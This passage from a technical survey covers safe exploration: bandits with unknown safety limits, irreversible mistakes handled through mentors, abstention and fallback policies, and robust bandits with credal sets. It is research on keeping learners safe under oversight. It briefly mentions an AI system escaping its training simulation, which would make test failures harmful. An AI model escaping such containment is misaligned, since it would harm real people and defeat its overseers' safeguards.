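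With measurement noise of variance 1 and a probability of error of at most δ, the average number of samples must be at least

(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + (θ*/s*)² + (θ_i/s_i)²) / Δ_i²,

where the sum runs over the inferior drugs, Δ_i is the gap in safe benefit, and the asterisk marks the best drug. The 1 in the numerator is the usual cost of comparing arms. The other two terms are the cost of learning where each drug's safety limit lies. For the two drugs above, the numerator is 7.25, so the unknown limits make the lower bound about seven times as high. With δ = 5% it is 41 samples. The bound applies even to a learner who may use any safe dose from the first round, so it does not include the cost of starting low.

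Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for benefits and side effects that rise with the dose but need not be proportional to it. It requires a bound on how quickly side effects can rise, and it must be allowed to exceed the safety limit slightly. Unlike SafeOpt, their algorithms include a rule for when to stop and announce the best drug.

In another version of the problem, the learner may test unsafe options, and only its final recommendation has to be safe. This suits simulations, or laboratory tests that harm nobody. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2022 study by Camilleri and co-authors on active learning with safety constraints covers this case for linear rewards and a known, finite set of options. It guarantees that the recommendation is safe only to within a chosen tolerance. Some tolerance is hard to avoid, because distinguishing a risk of 10.1% from one of 10% takes hundreds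 of thousands of observations.

### Assumptions and rates compared

The table below omits constants, and it also omits logarithms from rates that contain a power of T. Regret is relative to the best arm overall for conservative methods, but for most of the others it is relative to the best option that meets the limit, so a strict limit also lowers the standard those methods have to reach.

| Method | What the learner must know | Safety guarantee | Regret or sample size |
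|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Which arm is the baseline | Total mean reward stays above a fixed share of the baseline's | √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) |
| Deb and colleagues | The baseline's expected costs | Total expected cost stays below a fixed multiple of the baseline's | √(KT) + K/α with neural networks |
| Amani and colleagues | A bound on the unknown vector, and how it determines safety | Expected limit holds in every round | T^(2/3), or √T with known slack at the best option |
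| Khezeli and Bitar | A baseline arm above the threshold | Expected reward stays above the threshold in every round | √T |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | A safe option with slack | Expected limit holds in every round | d√T, multiplied by a factor that grows as slack shrinks |
| Dragazis and Pacchiano | The dose-response curve and a bound on variability | Actual side effects stay below the limit with a chosen probability in each round | d√T |
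| Chen and colleagues, separate arms | The limit | About ln T unsafe plays | ln T |
| Chen and colleagues, linear | The limits and a bounded set of options | Total violation of about √T, or ln² T above a fixed tolerance | ln² T |
| Das and colleagues | The baseline policy and the arms' features | About d violations on average | d² ln² T |
| Wang and colleagues | A safe starting dose for each drug | Every dose is safe with high probability | At least about 1/Δ² samples per inferior drug, plus the cost of learning the limits |

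## When a mistake cannot be undone, 2016 to 2026

A conservative rule can make up for a failed experiment with the surplus it has built up, because a trial on one patient loses less than half a cure. Ordinary regret bounds also depend on a limit to how much one trial can lose. UCB1 tries every arm at least once, and when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no single try can add more than 1 to the regret. If one of ten untried drugs instead has a reward of −1,000,000, UCB1 still gives it to one patient, and the other 9,999 patients in the trial cannot make up for the loss, even if all of them recover.

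An error can also be irreversible because it limits what the learner can do afterwards. Bandit problems leave this out, since a choice never changes later options. In a Markov decision process, each action affects which state the learner is in next, and the reward depends on both the state and the action. A car that crashes, for example, enters a state in which careful driving no longer brings any reward. Theorems about such processes usually avoid the problem by assuming that someone returns the learner to the start at intervals, or that it can get from any state to any other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way to avoid it, which is to compare the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current state. By that measure, a learner in a trap has no regret, because every action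 there is equally bad.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call the basic difficulty the Heaven or Hell problem. A learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and has no way to tell which is which. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives a bandit version in which one action has an unboundedly good reward and the other an unboundedly bad one.

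Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, for 10,000 rounds. A learner that picks the first action with probability p loses about 10,000(1 − p) on average if that action leads to Heaven, and 10,000p if it leads to Hell. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is 5,000 or more. Confidence bounds do not help, because the learner has no data when it makes the only choice that affects its reward.

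Thorough exploration makes irreversible mistakes harder to avoid. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents whose expected future reward approaches the best they could achieve from their current situation. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation. The theorem excludes environments that give nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent there could stop exploring.

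Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Researchers have assumed that the learner has a training phase in which catastrophes do no harm, a mentor to ask, a safe way to decline to act, or a cautious policy to fall back on.

### A harmless training phase

Some systems can make their worst mistakes in a simulation, or on paper, where a reviewer checks each decision before it is carried out. *Online Learning 2*, a post presenting an idea of Jessica Taylor's, treats this as a bandit problem with a free exploration phase. The arms might be ten programs that prescribe drugs. During the exploration phase, the learner can run any program on a test case and see its reward and its risk of catastrophe. It must then choose one program for real patients, and that program must almost never cause a catastrophe.

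The payoff is the reward minus the risk divided by τ, where τ is the risk that the designers tolerate. If τ is one in a million, a catastrophe that is sure to happen lowers the payoff by a million times the largest reward. Median Elimination would eventually find a good arm, but the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the range of payoffs, which here multiplies that number by a trillion.

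Testers are unlikely to find a rare danger by sampling ordinary cases. Suppose a program gives a fatal prescription to patients with a disorder that affects one person in a million. Testers would have to draw about three million ordinary cases for a 95% chance of including such a patient. If they suspect the disorder is a problem and make 1% of the test cases patients who have it, they need only about 300. The disorder is then 10,000 times as common in the tests as in life, so importance weighting counts each of these deaths as 1/10,000 to correct the estimated death rate.

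Taylor's learner samples from a guess of this kind about where catastrophes are likely. For every arm, the guess must give each input at least 1/a of that input's probability among the arm's catastrophes. In the example, all the program's catastrophes involve the disorder and the guess gives the disorder a probability of 1%, so a is 100. After weighting, no single test case can count for more than a times the arm's true risk. Taylor also caps the penalty for arms that are far too risky, and shows that an arm close to the best in the capped problem is also close to the best in the original. The sample size then grows with a², which is 10,000 here, and no longer depends on how rare catastrophes are.

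A commenter objected that a simpler method, testing each arm repeatedly on the suspicious inputs and rejecting it if it fails, gives much the same result. The number of tests it needs is proportional to a, as with the 300 cases above. The reply conceded that the square is almost certainly unnecessary. The one remaining difference it named is that the post's method can accept a small risk in exchange for a higher reward, while the simple test allows no risk.

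The benefit depends on the guess. If the testers have not thought of the disorder and leave it at its natural frequency, *a* is a million and they have gained nothing. The post says a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every input may be very hard to find. It also assumes that at least one arm carries no risk and that the learner knows how often each kind of input will occur in use.

The post also warns that failures during training stop being harmless if the AI system escapes its simulation. The same would be true if a configuration error connected the test machines to real systems without anyone noticing.

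### Asking a mentor

A learner can ask for help instead of trying an action that might be catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the probability of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

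The product makes this a much stricter standard than ordinary regret. A learner that adds a risk of 0.01% in each round has an average regret of 0.0001, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 37%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want the total regret to tend to zero as the horizon grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

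To act without asking, the learner has to draw on similar cases. The assumption that allows this is local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

Local generalisation alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks questions tends to zero, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems where the mentor is always safe. Their construction divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/2 times the section's width in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the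 edges, knowing the safe action in one section does not help the learner identify the safe action in the next.

With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. If the learner asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It is then wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With as many sections as rounds, each mistake would carry so little risk that the learner would have at least an e^(−L/2), or 61%, chance of avoiding catastrophe.

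The positive theorem also assumes that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is not too rich. The usual measure of richness for two actions is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. Policies that operate on every tumour above a certain size have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them operates on the smaller of two tumours and leaves the larger. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that the tumour policies do not meet.

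Under these conditions, the total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) ln T, where n is the dimension of the input. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help tend to zero as T grows. The algorithm weights each policy in the class by how well it has predicted the mentor, and asks for help when an input is unfamiliar.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still earn very little reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether it could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. A year later, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, even with infinitely many states. They measure regret by running the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state, so a learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

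Their algorithm uses two kinds of question. This is how it works with one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

- The learner asks at random in about 1,000 rounds. This teaches it enough about the mentor that it prefers a different action in only about 10 rounds.
- It also asks whenever it has no record of the mentor taking its preferred action within a distance of 0.01. About 100 such questions per action cover the whole range.
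- Any remaining mistake adds a risk of at most 0.01L, so the total added risk is about 0.1L.

At longer horizons, the distance shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, so the total risk falls. If the learner has a probability R of leaving the mentor's path in a way that matters, its regret is at most (T + 1)R, because leaving the path can lose it at most about T rounds of reward. In the example, this bound is about 1,000 out of 10,000. In general, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

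This exponent is close to 1 unless n is small. With ten dimensions, the same calculation gives 6,600 questions in 10,000 rounds, because the learner has to cover a ten-dimensional space with the mentor's examples. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples would make many of the questions unnecessary. The theorem also compares the learner only with its mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is careless.

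### Traps and pessimism

Two earlier results let the learner outperform its mentor. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumes an advisor who never enters a trap and takes the best action at least occasionally. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At intervals it draws one hypothesis from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action cannot lead to a trap, and the learner takes it. Otherwise the learner delegates the choice to the advisor.

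The advisor can be very poor at earning reward. In an ordinary bandit problem, where nothing is a trap, an advisor who picks arms at random qualifies, and always delegating to this advisor would give linear regret. Kosoy's learner still approaches the best possible reward. For a discount factor of 0.9999, or a horizon of about 10,000 rounds, the share of reward lost has a bound of order 0.1, and the number of delegations has a bound of order 10. Both bounds also include a factor that grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses this factor is over 30, so the bound on lost reward is uninformative until the horizon exceeds a million rounds.

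*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the finite list with a countable set of world-models, which can depend on the whole history. The agent ranks the models by current probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities sum to at least β, and follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. This pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so a mentor does the exploring. The agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

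In the limit, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For every event E in a chosen complexity class, meaning that a program can recognise it within certain limits of time and memory, the agent never causes E for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w),

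where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c_E is a constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a second world-model, identical to the true one except that all reward stops once E happens. Until then, no data can distinguish the two, so the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction c_E of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always includes the second model among those it considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or defers to the mentor. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. However, with w = 1% and c_E = 0.1%, limiting the failure probability to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%.

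The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to do something useful but unprecedented. The agent is also idealised, because nobody can compute its beliefs for a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its properties. They give no rate at which the agent's reward approaches the mentor's, whereas both Kosoy and Plaut et al. prove finite bounds under narrower assumptions.

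### The option to abstain

A mentor may be too expensive, or absent when the learner needs help. Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Their learner already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions, such as one that flies a delivery drone in calm weather. In each round, the learner sees an input x, a list of n numbers whose distance from zero measures how unfamiliar the conditions are. It then either runs the policy, called committing, or abstains for a reward of 0.

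A learner that commits earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive at zero and changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the learner abstains, it does not find out what committing would have earned. The conservative rules, by contrast, rely on a baseline with known slack and a limit on how much one bad choice can lose.

Two short proofs show why a learner needs caution and why caution sometimes fails. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, and the inputs come from a distribution with such heavy tails that their average distance from zero, E‖x‖, is infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round, as UCB1 would to try out an arm, has an expected regret of at least L·E‖x‖ − 1, which is infinite. Extreme inputs are rare, so most runs need not go badly, but the possible losses on those inputs are large enough to make the average infinite.

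Suppose that every input lies at a distance of T, the number of rounds. A fair coin decides whether the policy works everywhere, so that committing always earns 1, or fails with distance, so that committing earns 1 − LT. The learner has no evidence of which case holds until it commits. If it never commits, it loses T when the policy works, an average of T/2. If it commits even once, it loses at least LT − 1 when the policy fails, an average of at least (LT − 1)/2. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the average regret is about 5,000 or more whether or not it commits. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with a third choice, abstention, which avoids the catastrophe but still incurs high regret.

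Their algorithm abstains on every input outside a trusted region of radius ln T around zero. It divides the region into cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward in each. Inside the region, it commits unless the cube's upper confidence bound is below zero. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the region extends to a distance of 9.2, so a single mistaken commitment can lose only about 9. The radius grows with the horizon because larger individual losses are tolerable over a longer run.

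For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. Both terms grow more slowly than T. The last term is the cost of abstaining on distant inputs where the policy might have worked. It is negligible for normally distributed inputs, but for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution about 7% of inputs fall outside the region at 10,000 rounds, which could cost up to 690.

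The other term gets much larger as the number of dimensions, n, increases, because the number of cubes grows exponentially with n. With L + σ² equal to 1 and other constants left out, the term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about 10^99 rounds in five.

Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds, averaging ten runs. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a version of UCB1 that divides the inputs into cells. The inputs were either normal or Cauchy, and the reward for committing was either 1 for every input x or 1 − |x|. The new algorithm had low regret in all four settings. UCB1 did well when committing always earned 1. With a reward of 1 − |x|, it did well on normal inputs, because extreme inputs were rare, but its regret on Cauchy inputs was enormous.

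These settings contain the exact difficulty that the algorithm addresses, and none of the competing algorithms was designed to avoid large losses. Liaw and Plaut could not find a risk-sensitive method that allowed a fair comparison. The algorithm also has to know L and the noise level. A wrong value of L could make the trusted region dangerous, because a policy whose reward falls faster than expected can do great damage within a distance of 9. A long enough run makes up for any finite loss in this model, so no error is strictly irreversible, as falling into a trap would be.

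### A cautious policy to fall back on

Engineers often have a safe but slow policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this policy as a fallback while the learner looks for a better one. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, must keep each episode's expected total cost below a budget, where cost measures harm such as hitting an obstacle.

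Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches at once. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. An action with an estimated further cost of 5 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 7 triggers the switch. The learner can take risks that the cautious policy would avoid, as long as it could still switch afterwards and stay within the budget.

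SOOPER trains its policy in a model of the world learned from its own data. In this model, an episode ends whenever the safety rule would switch to the cautious policy, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. The learner therefore does better to avoid ending early if it can safely earn more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will narrow the cost estimates and allow bolder actions later.

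Wendl and colleagues proved that with high probability every episode meets the constraint, and that regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) √N. Here Γ is the maximum information gain from about N ln N observations, the same quantity that appears in the Gaussian process bounds. This bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which holds for very smooth systems but not for rougher ones. The proof also needs a known bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics, and Fiedler and colleagues found that engineers could not supply such a bound for SafeOpt. The practical version estimates its uncertainty from several neural networks instead, so its safety depends on how good those estimates are.

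SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning in all five simulated tasks, although the cautious policy came from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. No other method that also met the constraint earned clearly more reward. SOOPER also worked when the only input for balancing a pole on a cart was small greyscale images, and when the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps. In five runs on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without breaking the constraint.

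SOOPER limits expected cost, and the learner returns to a starting state after each episode, so a toy car that hits a tyre can start again. Wendl and colleagues say that learning from a single run without resets and enforcing limits in particular states are still unsolved problems. Their method is therefore better suited to systems that can survive an occasional failure.

### Which assumptions can a deployed system meet?

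A harmless training phase is realistic for dangers that testers can imagine and reproduce, such as a known drug interaction. It protects much less against harms nobody has thought of, and it stays harmless only while the tests are securely separated from the real world.

Mentors are most plausible where people already work beside the machine, as a surgeon might with a surgical robot, and where the machine can wait for an answer. A car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres in a second, so it would have to ask well before the danger arrives. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a plan that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never cause that disaster when acting alone. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action, as in all the theorems above, rather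 than approve or veto the machine's choice.

Abstaining is safe for a drone on the ground, but not for a drone in flight or a surgical robot halfway through an operation. A fallback policy handles such cases better because it can land the drone or close the wound, but someone has to verify that it works from every state in which the learner might use it. Either method can also support a mentor by keeping the system safe until help arrives.

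A further difficulty for methods that rely on similarity is that the learner has to recognise when a case is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues liken their distance measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call such detection a major open problem. Their example is two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the spots differ in the way that matters despite their close sizes. A learner that measures only size would treat the larger spot as familiar, and would neither ask nor abstain.

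## When the learner's model is wrong, 1995 to 2026

The learner that measures only the size of an X-ray spot fails because its assumption about which spots are alike is false. Every guarantee for stochastic bandits, where each arm has a fixed reward distribution, depends on assumptions that could also be false. UCB1 assumes that an arm's rewards are independent draws from one distribution, and a linear bandit rule assumes that mean rewards are linear in the arm's features. The general assumption is that the true environment is one of those the learner considers, which learning theorists call realisability.

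UCB1 has no randomness, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice. Suppose there are two arms, and in each round the opponent assigns a reward of 0 to the arm UCB1 is about to play and 1 to the other. After 10,000 rounds, UCB1 has a total reward of 0. The rewards of the two arms add up to 10,000, so playing the better arm in every round would have given at least 5,000.

### Why other agents break the assumption

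Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that realisability works only when the learner is more expressive than its environment, so that it can represent whatever the environment might do. This condition is plausible for a doctor comparing two drugs, but it fails when the environment contains other agents as capable as the learner.

Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may be too complicated to belong to H. For example, if H contains only strategies that react to the last ten rounds, a player will generally need a longer record to work out which one the opponent is using. So if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob needs one outside it, and Alice's assumption about Bob is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural,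 general class that includes strategies that can learn to do well against every member of the class. Kosoy and Pathak still described it as open in October 2026. A similar problem arises when two agents run similar source code, or when one can predict the other's actions.

### Exp3

The older way to avoid relying on a wrong model is to assume nothing about how rewards arise. In an adversarial bandit problem, each arm has an arbitrary sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, set before play begins. Auer and colleagues, in a paper first published in 1995, use the example of routing data through a network, where the rewards from each route may not follow a fixed distribution.

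The Exp3 algorithm picks arms at random so that an opponent cannot predict its choices. It keeps a weight w_i for each arm, starting at 1, and each round has three steps.

- The learner draws an arm, choosing arm i with probability p_i = (1 − γ) w_i / Σ_j w_j + γ/K. The number γ sets how often it ignores the weights and picks any arm.
- It sees the reward x of the arm it played and estimates that arm's reward as x/p_i. It enters 0 for every other arm.
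- It multiplies each arm's weight by exp(γ × estimate / K), which changes only the arm it played.

The second step is the importance weighting that active learners apply to labels, and it makes the estimate correct on average.

With two arms and γ = 0.1, each arm starts with a 50% probability of being chosen. A reward of 1 counts as 2, which multiplies the arm's weight by 1.11 and raises its probability to 52%. If an arm's probability has fallen to 10%, a reward of 1 counts as 10 and multiplies its weight by 1.65. No probability can fall below 5%, so the learner still tries every arm and will detect when one that used to fail starts to produce rewards.

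Let G be the total reward of the best single arm. Auer and colleagues proved that for every assignment of rewards,

G − E[Exp3's total reward] ≤ (e − 1) γ G + K ln K / γ.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. The learner's own rewards limit how fast this sum can grow, apart from a correction for noise in the estimates. The sum is also at least the weight of the best arm, which grows exponentially with that arm's estimated total reward, so the learner's total reward cannot be far below the best arm's. Since G is at most T, the best choice of γ gives a regret bound of 2.63√(TK ln K).

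For two arms and 10,000 rounds, γ is 0.009 and Exp3's regret bound is 310, well below UCB1's worst-case guarantee of 858. UCB1's guarantee is better on easy problems at long horizons. With a million patients and a gap of 0.1, its regret bound is 1,105, while Exp3's is about 3,100. The worst-case lower bound of order √(KT) also applies to adversarial problems, so Exp3's rate is within a factor of √(ln K) of the best possible.

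### What the best arm in hindsight leaves out

Exp3 is compared with the best fixed arm in hindsight, which can be as weak a standard as the single colour in Recht's guessing game. No strategy in that game could match a comparator that could change its answer every round. Auer and colleagues therefore let the comparator switch arms and proved a bound that grows with the number of switches. For a known limit of about S switches, regret is of order √(SKT ln(KT)). Ignoring constants, with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,400 for ten switches and more than 10,000 for a thousand.

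The comparator also ignores how another agent would have reacted to different choices. Suppose a learner and an opponent each decide in every round whether to cooperate. Both get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 1. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, the learner gets more in that round by not cooperating. A learner with low regret must therefore almost never cooperate, which earns it about 0.2 per round, whereas always cooperating would have earned it 0.6.

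### Large classes of policies

A learner can also compete with a class of policies, such as rules that choose a treatment from a patient's medical record. Auer and colleagues showed that regret against the best of N policies can be of order √(KT ln N). For two treatments, 10,000 patients and a million policies, this is about 530, ignoring constants.

Natural policy classes can be far larger. Twenty yes-or-no facts distinguish about a million kinds of patient, and a policy may give either treatment to each kind. The number of policies, N, is then 2 to the power of about a million, so ln N is about 730,000 and the bound for a trial of 10,000 patients is over 120,000.

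The logarithm appears because all the policies choose between the same two treatments, so one patient's result is evidence about many policies. A million unrelated robot controllers would each be a separate arm, and trying one would provide no evidence about the others. With infinitely many unrelated arms, an opponent can hide one arm with a reward of 1 among arms with a reward of 0, and the learner will almost certainly never find it.

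An agnostic guarantee compares the learner with a class of policies and assumes nothing about the environment. According to Kosoy and Pathak, such guarantees usually require too much data in reinforcement learning, however much computing power the learner has. In supervised learning, the obstacle is often computation, even for problems that are easy under realisability.

### Credal sets

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) still assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but each hypothesis describes the environment only partly. A hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set, a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

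*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces these sets to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley. The sets represent Knightian uncertainty, which no single distribution can express. A standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below 1/3. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think it is above 1/3. Both choices make sense for someone who allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3 and judges each bet by its worst case. In the worst case, the chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

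In an imprecise bandit, the learner picks an arm in each round and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution, which determines its reward. Let v(x) be the lowest expected reward that arm x's credal set allows, and let V* be the highest v(x) of any arm, both under the true hypothesis. Regret is

R_T = T V* − E[total reward over T rounds].

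Suppose arm A's success rate may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, while arm B's is exactly 0.4. A counts as 0.3, its lowest rate, so the benchmark is B's 0.4 per round, or 4,000 successes in 10,000 rounds. If the adversary always gives A its lowest rate, a learner that plays only A has a regret of 1,000. If the adversary always gives A its highest rate, a learner that plays only B has zero regret, although A would have produced 6,000 successes. The standard used for Exp3 compares the learner with the best arm in hindsight, which here is A, so the same choices would have a regret of 2,000. A learner that plays A while its rate is 0.6 does not need to learn that the rate could drop to 0.3, because it is already beating the benchmark.

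For two arms, Exp3 already solves this problem. The arm with the best worst case earns at least V* per round on average, and Exp3's total reward over 10,000 rounds is at most 310 below that arm's. The new framework is useful when there are infinitely many arms and the hypotheses relate them to one another. Kosoy gave a learner whose regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, on a broad class of linear problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) renamed the problem robust bandits, improved the bounds and extended the framework to reinforcement learning. Neither paper showed that such a learner could run in a reasonable time.

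### An efficient learner for the linear case

Kosoy and Pathak found a version for which this is possible. Arms x and outcomes y are points in two balls, and the reward is a known linear function of both. The true hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the learner does not know the matrices B and C or the vector d. The adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes whose average meets this condition.

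In a small example, an arm is a number x between −1 and 1, an outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is y₁ + y₂. The hidden rule sets the average of y₁ to x/2, and the adversary controls y₂. At x = 1, the average of y₁ is 0.5, so the average of y₂ must be at least −0.87 to stay within the disc. The worst-case average reward is therefore −0.37, the best that any arm can guarantee. At x = 0, it is −1.

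The simpler of the two learners keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. This ellipsoid starts very small and grows when something new happens, whereas the one for ordinary linear bandits shrinks around a single unknown vector. The learner plays one arm for each block of n rounds.

- If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, the learner plays that arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes inside.
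- After the block, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. When the ellipsoid contains few outcomes, an arm's worst case looks better than it is, so the learner tries it and either gets the reward it expected or discovers a new outcome.

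Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are about ln n of them. The learner may lose order n in a block that leads to an enlargement. In any other block, the average outcome was already in the ellipsoid, and the learner loses only about 1/√n per round because of noise. The total regret is about n ln n + T/√n, and setting n to T^(2/3) makes it of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, this means 22 blocks of up to 465 rounds.

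The second learner reaches √T with two changes. When it scores an arm, it adds √T times a penalty to the reward of outcomes outside the ellipsoid, instead of ignoring them. The penalty is the squared size of the combination of arm and outcome, measured so that it equals 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. The learner also ends a block when the number of rounds multiplied by the penalty of the average outcome reaches 1, so a block lasts two rounds if that penalty is 0.5 and a hundred if it is 0.01. Each block then loses on the order of √T however long it lasts, plus about 1/√T per round for noise, and there are about ln T blocks. Since ordinary linear bandits are a special case, no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

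Choosing the arm is the hard computation, because the learner has to maximise a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single quadratic problem with six constraints in any number of dimensions. Daniel Bienstock's algorithm, published in 2016, solves such problems in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T from their notes.

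The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be useful in practice. For the first several trillion rounds of the small example, the bound exceeds the loss from always playing the worst arm.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show that slightly more general problems are NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of them would give an efficient randomised method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

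One such change is to let the arms fill a cube instead of a ball. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and about a million corners. Given a network of 20 nodes, Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis in which each corner represents a way of dividing the nodes into two groups, and the corner's worst-case reward rises with the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm then means finding the division that cuts the most links, which is NP-hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Running a low-regret learner against a simulated adversary that always chooses the worst permitted outcome would solve this problem, because most of the arms the learner played would have to be nearly the best.

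Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in other dimensions) has the same effect. So does letting the outcome's coefficients in the hidden rule depend on the arm, as Kosoy's broader class of problems allows. If the arms form a simplex, however, the problem stays easy, because the learner can run Exp3 on the corners, and a simplex has only one more corner than it has dimensions.

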